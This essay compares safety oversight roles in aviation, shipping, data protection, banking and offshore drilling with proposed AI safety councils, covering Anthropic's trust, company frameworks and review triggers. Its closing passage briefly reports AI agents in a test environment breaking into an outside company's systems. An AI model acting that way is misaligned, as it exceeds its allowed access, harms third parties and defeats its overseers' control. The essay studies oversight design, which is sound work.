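An airline's director of safety holds a full-time post but has no stated power to ground an aircraft. The current rule for large carriers, eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, lists the director alongside the heads of operations and maintenance, the chief pilot and the chief inspector. The airline must describe the director's authority in its manual and notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within ten days of any change or vacancy in the post. The FAA therefore learns quickly when the post is vacant, but not whether the airline listened to the director.

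In December 1994 more than a thousand industry and government officials met in Washington and agreed that all commercial air carriers should voluntarily set up safety departments. A year later the FAA required large airlines to have a director of safety. The rule didn't specify whom the director should report to, but a bulletin to inspectors, FAA's *14 CFR Part 121 and 135 Air Carrier Safety Departments, Programs* (1999), recommended that the director report directly to the chief executive and be as separate from other departments as possible. It also recommended that the director have extensive operational experience in aviation, which makes it harder for a chief pilot to dismiss the director as an outsider.

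The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2025) requires every airline to identify an accountable executive who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff they need, and remains ultimately responsible for their safety. The executive signs the safety policy and appoints managers who look for hazards, monitor the controls and report back regularly. The airline must also specify which levels of management may accept a safety risk.

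An accountable executive cannot underfund the safety department and then blame it for an accident. But the role does not make that executive independent, since the same person is often also responsible for profits. In 2024 the FAA extended these requirements to aircraft manufacturers, giving existing ones until May 2027 to comply.

Under separate FAA rules, the power to stop a particular flight lies with its captain and a dispatcher, who plans and follows the flight from the ground. They share responsibility for releasing it, and the dispatcher must cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it can't operate safely.

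Shipping companies divide the work in a similar way. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The British inquiry found that captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and that managers ashore had dismissed the request. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which the International Maritime Organization adopted in 1993, provides a way for such requests to reach a company's top management.

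The International Safety Management Code is part of Irish law through the *Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management) (Amendment) Regulations, 1999*. Under section 4 of the code, each company designates someone ashore who has direct access to the highest level of management. The designated person monitors each ship's safety and sees that it gets adequate resources and support. The master, or captain, keeps "overriding authority" over safety decisions on board.

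Ireland added firmer duties, requiring the designated person to ensure that each ship has the crew, equipment and maintenance it needs. The company must choose someone with enough experience of operating ships. Government officers can detain a ship or suspend the company's operations. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority expects crew of every rank to be able to reach the designated person, but does not expect that person to be available around the clock, according to its *Designated persons*.

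Access to top management helps only if the designated person knows that something is wrong. In October 2015 the American cargo ship El Faro was taking on water in Hurricane Joaquin when its captain phoned the company's designated person. He got voicemail, then an answering service, and finally spoke to the designated person about half an hour before the ship sank, killing all 33 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board put most of the blame on the captain's failure to avoid the storm, but found that the company's inadequate oversight and safety management had also contributed.

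### Job protection without a power to stop

Data protection officers have the strongest job protection in the table but no power to stop anything. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires one at public authorities other than courts, and at organisations whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data such as health records.

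The data protection officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it obeys the law and is the regulator's contact point. The organisation must involve the officer early in every data protection issue and supply the necessary resources. It may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. If managers ignore the officer's advice, the project goes ahead unless a regulator intervenes. European regulators can ban the processing of personal data, so managers have some reason to follow the officer's advice.

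A German case tested how far the protection reaches. A man the court called FC was data protection officer at the chipmaker X-FAB and also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. In December 2017 X-FAB removed him as data protection officer at the request of the regional data protection authority. The company argued that the two roles conflicted. FC sued to keep the post.

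German law permits the removal of a data protection officer only for a serious reason, even when the removal has nothing to do with how the officer did the job. The EU's highest court accepted this extra protection in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), but held that national law may not keep someone in the post who lacks the necessary qualifications, fails to perform the tasks or has lost independence through a conflict of interest.

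The CJEU also held that a data protection officer may have other jobs, but not one that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer would then be reviewing his or her own decisions. National courts must apply this test to the facts of each organisation. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court decided for X-FAB because the chair of a works council helps decide what employee data the council demands and how it uses them.

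Despite this protection, a company can lawfully remove an officer for incompetence, so a company that wants to punish an officer has a reason to allege incompetence. The officer must then persuade a court that the stated reason is not the real one.

In 2023, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, coordinated an investigation by 25 of them into whether the rules on data protection officers work in practice. It analysed more than 17,000 replies from organisations and officers. According to the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), most officers said that they received no instructions on how to do their work and that their organisations usually consulted them and followed their opinions quite well. The board added that this was still not the case for too many officers.

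Some of the individual answers raise concerns about officers' independence. Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all* reports that 13.82% of respondents said the data protection officer received instructions, and 17% said the officer took part in decisions about processing personal data. Only 47% of officers managed their budget independently. The EDPB also found a risk of conflicts of interest, despite its earlier guidelines and the X-FAB judgment.

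These figures probably overstate how well the system works. Organisations have a motive to tell their regulator that they obey the law, and a survey of serving officers leaves out those who have lost the post. The survey measured officers' working conditions, so it can't show whether personal data became safer.

### Bank risk officers and the financial crisis

Banking offers better evidence on results, because a bank's losses are public and a crisis tests many banks at once. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) applies to US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $100 billion in assets. Each must appoint a chief risk officer with experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The officer oversees company-wide limits on risk, monitors compliance with them, and reports weaknesses and new risks to the board's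 risk committee.

The officer reports directly to both that committee and the chief executive, so the chief executive can't keep a warning from the directors by not passing it on. The officer's pay must also be consistent with an objective assessment of risk, which would rule out, for instance, a bonus that depended mainly on trading profits. The rule doesn't give the officer a veto over loans or trades.

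It also does not specify who may dismiss the officer. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended in 2015 that a bank should remove its chief risk officer only with the board's approval, and should generally disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

A dispute at the British bank HBOS illustrates the value of such a rule. In 2009, after the bank had needed a taxpayer rescue, its former head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the bank it was growing too fast, and that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him. Crosby denied wrongdoing, and the bank's auditor, KPMG, had investigated the claims and sided with the bank. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the bank's risk function had been weak and had lower standing than the lending divisions.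 That doesn't settle why Moore lost his job, but an explanation to the supervisor at the time would have helped.

#### What the bank studies found

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected details by hand on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organised risk management. They combined these into an index of how strong each company's risk controls were. A company scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives. Companies with high scores in 2006, before the crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008.

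The economists then examined 2000 to 2008, accounting for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. They also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any trait that stays constant. Higher scores still went with lower risk, and Ellul and Yerramilli got the same result when they allowed for the possibility that past risk had influenced a company's controls.

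A later version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), covered 1995 to 2010 and appeared in *The Journal of Finance* in 2013. Companies with higher scores went on to have less exposure to rare but very large losses (tail risk) and a higher return on assets. Those that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied whom chief risk officers reported to at several hundred US banks. Share prices and return on equity held up better in 2007 and 2008 at banks where the chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of the chief executive. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no significant relationship with performance, and some had a negative one.

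#### Why the correlations do not settle cause

Cautious directors may both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid risky loans. The two would then go together even if the officer had no influence. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, half have cautious boards and half have bold ones. In a crisis, every cautious bank loses 10% of its value and every bold bank loses 30%, whatever its risk officer does. Of the 50 cautious banks, 40 have a strong officer, compared with only 10 of the 50 bold ones.

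The 50 banks with strong officers then lose 14% on average, and the other 50 lose 26%. A researcher who saw only the officers and the losses might credit the officers with the gap of 12 percentage points. Comparing a bank with itself over time helps if the board's attitude never changes, but not if new directors hire a strong risk officer and cut back on risky lending in the same year.

According to *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), the limited evidence suggests that a bank's overall governance determines how strong its risk function is. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2012) found that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 financial crisis also tended to do badly in 2007 and 2008, and attributed this to lasting features of the banks, such as their business model or culture.

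Bias can also make good risk officers look less useful than they are, because a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger officer to manage it.

A better test would compare banks that had to appoint a risk officer with similar banks that did not. The Federal Reserve's rule might have allowed this comparison, since it applies only to banks above a certain size. But those banks also faced tougher capital and liquidity requirements, which could explain any improvement. The studies make it more plausible that a strong and independent risk officer reduces losses, but they are better evidence for the whole package of controls than for any particular reporting line.

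### Deepwater Horizon and unused stop-work authority

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from Transocean, was finishing an exploration well in the Gulf of Mexico. Both companies had policies that anyone on board could and should stop unsafe work. On the evening of 20 April, oil and gas burst up the well and exploded. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days.

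A few hours earlier the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well would keep oil and gas out. They reduced the pressure inside the well and watched whether it rose again. In a sealed well the pressure would have stayed at zero, but it kept rising after the crew released it and eventually reached 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe.

One of the rig's supervisors explained the reading as a "bladder effect", in which heavy drilling fluid presses on a rubber seal and raises the pressure below it. BP's representative asked for another test on a separate pipe leading into the well. No fluid flowed from that pipe for 30 minutes, and the men decided the well had passed, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 pounds.

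The presidential commission on the spill concluded in 2011 that the people on the drill floor had misread the test and that oil and gas could enter the well. It also found that neither BP nor Transocean had an internal procedure for carrying out or interpreting this kind of test, or had formally trained its staff to do so. Unlike a range safety officer, who has a line on a map to go by, the people on the drill floor had to judge a strange reading for which an experienced colleague had offered an explanation.

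The offshore regulator, which investigated jointly with the US Coast Guard, found that the crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings had contributed to the blowout. Crew members might have hesitated because the well was weeks behind schedule and tens of millions of dollars over budget. They might also have worried about being punished for speaking up. In a survey on the rig the month before, 46% of the crew members who took part felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

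The survey can't show that fear kept anyone quiet on 20 April. The same reviewers rated the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management, and senior managers from both companies were on board that day partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. More probably, the men who accepted the test believed that the well was safe, in which case they had no reason to use their stop-work authority, however well the policy protected them.

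A second problem appeared after the explosions, when the crew needed to disconnect the rig from the well. The ISM Code, which gives the master overriding authority, applied to rigs of this kind. But the Coast Guard found that the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig, had misclassified it through a clerical error. This allowed a manager to be in command while the rig was attached to the well, with the master taking over when it was moving or in an emergency. With the rig on fire, the master asked the manager for permission to disconnect. The Coast Guard concluded that confusion over who was in command may have affected the decision. A crew member did activate the disconnect system, but it failed.

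US regulators addressed both problems. Their 2013 rules require offshore operators to give all workers the authority to stop work when there is imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and to identify in advance the one person with ultimate authority over work on the rig. Separate drilling rules require operators to submit their pressure test procedure beforehand, including the criteria for a successful result.

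## Where the council sits, who its members are and what makes it independent

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had the right to stop an unsafe job, but their employers wanted the well finished. Members of a safety council can be in the same position. Their freedom to refuse depends largely on who appoints them, who can overrule them, and who can cut their budget or abolish the council.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of a board into five questions: what it is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and what resources it needs. The paper uses "ethics board" to mean any group intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, which includes safety councils.

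They listed six possible jobs for an ethics board: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, helping assess risks, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. They considered the decision to release a model one of the most important points to intervene. They conceded that an ethics board mostly supports or duplicates work done elsewhere in the company, and that other teams may become less thorough if they rely on it, but they still thought the extra layer was worth having when the stakes are high.

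A 2023 paper found only one ethics board that could bind its company, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. AI companies have since tried other arrangements. OpenAI created a board committee for safety, and Anthropic set up a trust that elects directors.

### Five legal forms

| Form | Example | Who appoints members | Who can overrule it | Who can defund or abolish it |
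|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management committee | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Senior managers | The chief executive | The chief executive |
| Board committee | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | The full board | The full board | The full board |
| Committee of a controlling nonprofit | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board |
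| Trust that elects directors | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | The directors, who may reject its advice | A large enough majority of shareholders, under terms described in 2023 |
| Outside body under contract | Meta's Oversight Board | Mostly the body itself, after the first members | Nobody, on matters the contract makes binding | The company, when the contract or funding runs out |

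A management committee is the easiest kind of council to create, but also to close. Its members know the models and can get information from colleagues informally, but they have little protection if they recommend something unpopular. Schuett and colleagues thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to make such a committee's decisions legally binding. It can still have influence, as DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee did when it played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes.

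A board committee can block a release on the board's behalf, and the chief executive has to comply. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets a board delegate nearly all its powers to a committee. Since the full board can take those powers back, the committee's independence depends on who elects the directors. Founders who hold most of the votes can eventually replace the members of a committee that keeps refusing them.

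If a nonprofit controls the company, the council can be a committee of the nonprofit's board, which puts it further from the shareholders. OpenAI has done this since it restructured in October 2025. State attorneys general supervise charities and can intervene if directors neglect the charitable purpose. But the same people may sit on both boards, and much of the nonprofit's wealth may be shares in the company.

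A nonprofit may also find it hard to use its legal powers. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Schuett and colleagues had listed employees' threats to resign among the ways to make a company follow its ethics board, but OpenAI's employees used that threat against the directors.

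Meta bound itself to its Oversight Board by contract. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members. Meta chose the trustees, but it can't punish the board for an unwelcome ruling by dismissing a member or withholding next month's funding. If Meta broke the contract, the worst legal consequence would be liability for the breach.

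The Oversight Board's decisions bind Meta only on particular posts, and its views on general policy are recommendations. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Three months later the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily.

A similar body for AI would need a contract that covered releases, and its members would need access to some of the company's most sensitive secrets. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to make such a strong commitment.

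### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value and no vote on most matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, this share generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic phased in this power over time and as it raised money.

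The Trust has used this power to appoint directors such as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It also advises management and approves some of the company's Risk Reports. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company has to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

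The trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do so. Those directors owe their duties to the company under Delaware law, so they may vote against the trustees' wishes. The trustees can then replace them, but probably not in time to affect a release planned for the following week.

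An empty seat can also leave the Trust without a majority. In early October 2026 common shareholders elected two of Anthropic's seven directors, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are its chief executive and president, and investors with preferred shares elected one. The Trust was entitled to four but had filled only three, because a director had resigned in May. By loops's account, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust's directors could therefore have lost a 3–3 vote to the executive they were supposed to oversee.

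#### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the IPO raised a record $81.3 billion.

The new shareholders got very little control. Anthropic arranged to issue one Class F share, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, to a company owned by its seven co-founders. Those matters include the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. All seven are still at the company, so four of them can outvote all the other shareholders on these matters.

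Reports differ on how many directors the Trust can choose alone. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says it can choose four of the seven. Head Topics' more detailed *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a republished news report, says the Trust elects three directors alone and nominates a fourth, whose appointment or removal requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The report predicted that the founders would control that committee.

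Both accounts fit the cover of Anthropic's filing, which states only that the Trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove the company's directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies under this kind of control. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

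If the more detailed account is right, the Trust cannot form a majority against the founders on its own. For example, the founders might want to release a model that the trustees think is unsafe. If the three directors the Trust chose by itself vote against release and the three the founders elected vote for it, the decision falls to a director whom both sides had to accept. That director may well side with the Trust, but the trustees could not replace one who didn't.

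Shareholders may also be able to take away the Trust's powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that a supermajority of shareholders could amend the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The trust agreement was not public in early October, so outsiders could not check the exact conditions.

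The listing thus protects Anthropic's safety policy better from outside investors than from the founders. That is reasonable if investors are the main danger, but less reassuring if the founders come under competitive pressure, because the Trust would then have to restrain the people with the most power to resist it.

A legal check on Anthropic's directors became easier to use. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders of an unlisted company need 2% of its shares to sue over that balance, or about $19 billion worth at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. For a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. However, courts give directors a lot of discretion, and people harmed by a model cannot use this provision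 unless they own shares.

The trustees come mostly from outside AI. In October they were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. One seat had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

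A trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar's work as a trustee was biased. A waiting period of two or three years would remove most of that incentive. Mowshowitz called the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees could make up for their limited technical background with their own expert staff.

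### The decision bodies at five companies

The table compares who reviews or approves risky models at five companies. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are based on the safety frameworks those companies published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the arrangements may have changed.

| Company | Body or decision-maker | Level | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
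| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; safety and risk committee; Long-Term Benefit Trust | Management, board and trust | Board and Trust must approve Risk Reports that rely partly on marginal risk |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council; Responsibility and Safety Council; Google's Trust and Compliance Council | Management | Review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold |
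| Meta | A leadership team, not named | Management | May approve, ask for more tests or require more safeguards |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Management; a board committee oversees policy | Make the final decision on deployment |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular risks; no council named | Management | Not stated |

Anthropic is the only one of the five companies compared here with a board committee specifically for safety. When the company filed to go public, the committee's members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A two-person committee can meet quickly, but it loses half its members if one is ill or has a conflict of interest.

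Google DeepMind names three councils but does not say which one handles a given case. At Meta and Microsoft, the people who make the final decision are part of the management that wants to sell the product. Microsoft has a long-standing advisory committee on AI ethics, Aether, which had 20 members when Schuett and colleagues counted them, but Microsoft's executives make the final decision.

At some of these companies, a board safety committee would be less independent than at others because its directors would owe their seats to a founder. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of them at Google's parent, Alphabet. xAI became part of SpaceX in 2026, and SpaceX's stock-market listing concentrated power with Elon Musk.

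### Choosing, paying and removing members

The first appointments matter most because the first members often choose the next ones. Schuett and colleagues recommended giving this task to a formation committee with enough time and expertise, like the one Meta used for its Oversight Board. They thought a council would be more independent if it appointed its own members after that. Members may choose people like themselves, so a charter could let employees and outsiders propose candidates.

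Most ethics boards benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. A frontier safety council also needs someone who understands the particular threat, such as a biologist who knows what makes a pathogen hard to produce. Senior members help an advisory body because executives take them more seriously. But if every member is famous and has another job, there may be nobody with time to read the test results.

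The boards that Schuett and colleagues examined had between 8 and 22 members. Larger boards have more knowledge and can divide the work, but find it harder to agree. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice. The one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group give the company's leadership a regular chance to drop a difficult member without having to explain why.

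Members also need protection from removal during their terms. Schuett and colleagues recommended allowing removal only by a special majority and only for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, but not for the substance of a member's decision. The GDPR protects data protection officers similarly, and the X-FAB case showed why the permitted reasons should include a conflict of interest.

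Unpaid council members can resign without losing income but have little time for the work, while well-paid members may fear losing their pay. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. With two official meetings a year, that came to $15,000. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly receive six-figure sums for part-time work.

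Shares in the company create a larger conflict. Suppose a council member earns $150,000 a year and owns $3 million of stock. If delaying a model would lower the share price by 10%, a vote to delay would cost the member $300,000, or two years' pay. Fixed cash pay avoids this problem, and outside members should hold no shares or options. Employees on a management committee will usually own stock, which is a good reason not to rely on that committee alone.

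A member with a conflict of interest in a decision should disclose it and leave the discussion. If the charter relies only on members to identify their own conflicts, some will miss them or keep quiet. An independent lawyer could check members' investments, consulting work and close relationships once a year and report to the council's chair.

The council also needs money that the managers it reviews cannot withhold. Meta arranged this for its Oversight Board, which had a budget of $20 million a year when Schuett and colleagues wrote. US law lets the audit committees of listed companies hire independent lawyers and other advisers, and requires the company to pay for them. No such law covers safety committees, so the council's charter has to grant the same right. Without it, a council that doubted the company's legal advice could consult only the company's own general counsel.

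#### Independence and inside knowledge

Outside members are freer to object but know less about the company. They depend on what managers send them. Schuett and colleagues warned that managers could withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents. Insiders are more likely to know that a test used an old version of the model, or that the engineer who ran it had doubts.

Research on boards of directors suggests that independence can do harm when members lack information about the company. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied American companies that had to add outside directors after the law and stock-exchange rules changed in the early 2000s. Performance improved where outsiders could easily get information about the business and worsened where they could not. The study measured profits and share values, not safety. But a frontier AI company is about as hard for an outsider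 to understand as any business, so independent members without access to information could make its decisions worse.

A council can keep its outside members better informed by giving them a few full-time staff with access to test results, and by letting members question engineers without their managers present. Schuett and colleagues suggested liaisons, members who sit in on the meetings of particular teams. These links should be formal, because a member who relies on friendly executives for information may hesitate to offend them. The off-site board at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was absent when workers could inspect the reactor lid, and an AI council could make a similar mistake by meeting only after testing ends.

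### Google's advisory council and Axon's ethics board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members came from outside the company and were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Two appointments were immediately controversial. Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, had opposed legal protections for transgender people, and Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company.

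More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James from the council. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced on Twitter that he was leaving it. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

Google could have argued that a public advisory body should include conservatives and people with experience of military technology. But it had not built support for the appointments among its employees, whose cooperation the council would have needed. The council would probably have lasted longer with different members but still had little influence, because it was to advise on broad questions a few times a year and had no power to stop a product.

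Axon's ethics board lasted longer and had at least one clear success. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. The board could not force the company to give up the product, but it gave its advice before Axon had announced any plans to sell it.

In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for Taser-armed drones to stop such attacks. Axon had not consulted its ethics board about using the drones in schools, and a majority of the board had recently advised against even a limited police trial of armed drones. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

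The resignations drew public attention to the plan but also ended the board's work. Axon later set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to give feedback on a limited number of products. A stronger charter would have required Axon to consult the first board before announcing any new weapon, and would have let members delay the announcement without resigning.

### Directors' duty to monitor central safety risks

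Directors have a legal reason to take product safety seriously. In a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting serious problems to them. Caremark had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors for referring patients.

Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors made no real attempt to set up such a system, or if they had one but deliberately ignored its warnings. Shareholders rarely win, because they must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

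The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened directors' duty of oversight in *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. A listeria outbreak caused by Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream had killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings, but the board's minutes contained no record that they had told the directors.

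Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that its managers gave the board regular reports on operations. The court did not think this was enough. Food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, so the directors needed their own way of monitoring it. The court allowed the case to proceed.

In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. By the shareholders' account, no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, and the audit committee focused on financial risks. The board did not regularly discuss safety or require managers to report on it, and employees' safety complaints had no reliable way of reaching the directors. The board treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem.

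The court let the main claims against the directors go forward. At that stage it had to assume the shareholders' allegations were true, and the case settled before trial. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

An AI company's board could avoid Boeing's omissions with fairly little effort by assigning frontier risks to a named committee, discussing them on a fixed schedule, requiring reports from the safety officer and keeping minutes. The minutes matter because shareholders, and later judges, rely on them to find out what the directors knew.

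This body of law gives less guidance on what the directors should decide. Delaware courts have been much more willing to hold directors to account for ignoring possible breaches of law than for taking a business risk that turned out badly. If no law forbids releasing a dangerous model, shareholders may have a weak case. Any damages go to the company, not to the people the model harmed. Delaware law also does not govern every AI developer. Microsoft, for example, is incorporated in Washington state. The duty gives directors a good reason to set up a reporting system, but it does not require them to give a council independent members or the power to refuse.

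### The charge that councils are for show

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical commitments that improve a company's reputation without changing what it does. A safety council can easily serve this purpose. Its well-known members impress the public, the company announces that experts reviewed its model, and nobody outside the company learns whether the experts objected.

The charter can make this harder. It could require the company to consult the council before announcing a product or setting a launch date. It could also give the council the right to publish its own summary of a decision, leaving out only information that would help an attacker. Outsiders should also be able to read the charter and see when the company changes it.

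These rules are easy to follow when the council and the company agree. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made a similar point about Anthropic, saying that the real test of its public purpose comes when public benefit becomes costly, according to Head Topics. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A delay that lost Anthropic a large customer would be better evidence of that commitment than the promise.

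A council that has never refused a release may still be effective, because teams may fix problems beforehand if they expect a refusal. Outsiders therefore need to know how often the council delayed a release, asked for more tests or added conditions, and how often executives rejected its advice. Even a good record is limited evidence. Axon's board would have looked effective after the facial recognition decision in 2019, but three years later the company announced armed drones for schools without consulting it.

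## What the council decides and how it reaches a decision

Axon could announce its armed drones without hearing from its ethics board because nothing required the company to consult it. A charter can require consultation by naming triggers, which are events that send a matter to the council whether or not managers think it needs a review. The team that wants to go ahead then assembles the evidence, a colleague argues against going ahead, the members vote, and the company records the decision with its reasons.

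In a hypothetical example, a company is training a model that writes software and wants its own engineers to use it as an agent. The model would carry out whole tasks by itself, with access to the company's code and parts of the internet. Customers might get the model some months later.

### Triggers

A charter can name seven kinds of event. The table applies each one to the coding model.

| Trigger | In the coding model's case | Would a charter limited to public release cover it? |
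|---|---|---|
| Large training run | The company starts training with far more computing power than before | No |
| Crossed capability threshold | Tests during training suggest the model can find unknown software flaws | Not until release |
| Test with safeguards removed | Testers switch off the model's refusals to measure its full ability | No |
| Internal deployment | Engineers start using the agent | No |
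| Major new tool or permission | The agent gets access to the internet | Only if customers get it too |
| Public release | Customers can use the model | Yes |
| Weakened safeguard | The company loosens a filter that blocks too many harmless requests | Only if the company counts this as a new release |

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is more exact about timing. Companies can adapt this example, but METR does not present it as its own recommendation. Under the framework, the developer runs quick tests each time a training run doubles its effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods. The developer also tests the model before giving it new tools, letting new teams use it or relying on it for significant internal operations. It does a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market and, with some exceptions, at least every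 six months for the most capable model on sale.

A council cannot meet for every quick test. The AI Safety Officer can clear unremarkable results and refer to the council any result that is near a threshold or that the testers cannot explain. The officer needs a written rule for what counts as near, because otherwise the officer will in practice be making the council's decisions.

Triggers for council review also have to be compulsory, because otherwise the people who want to go ahead can decide whether to have a review. In November 2026 OpenAI described a process that requires one safety review before staff can use a research model and another before outside customers can. But the company wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

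A weakened safeguard is probably the easiest trigger to miss, because the change looks like maintenance. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers significant changes to a model already in use if they mean the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Examples include letting customers train the model further and publishing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

### Risks before release

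A charter limited to public release would give the council no say over the coding model for most of its development. The most dangerous version of a model may exist only inside the company. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests, and gives it the best available supporting software, to find out what an attacker could get from the model. Someone could steal that version, or it could do damage itself if the test environment has a security flaw, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

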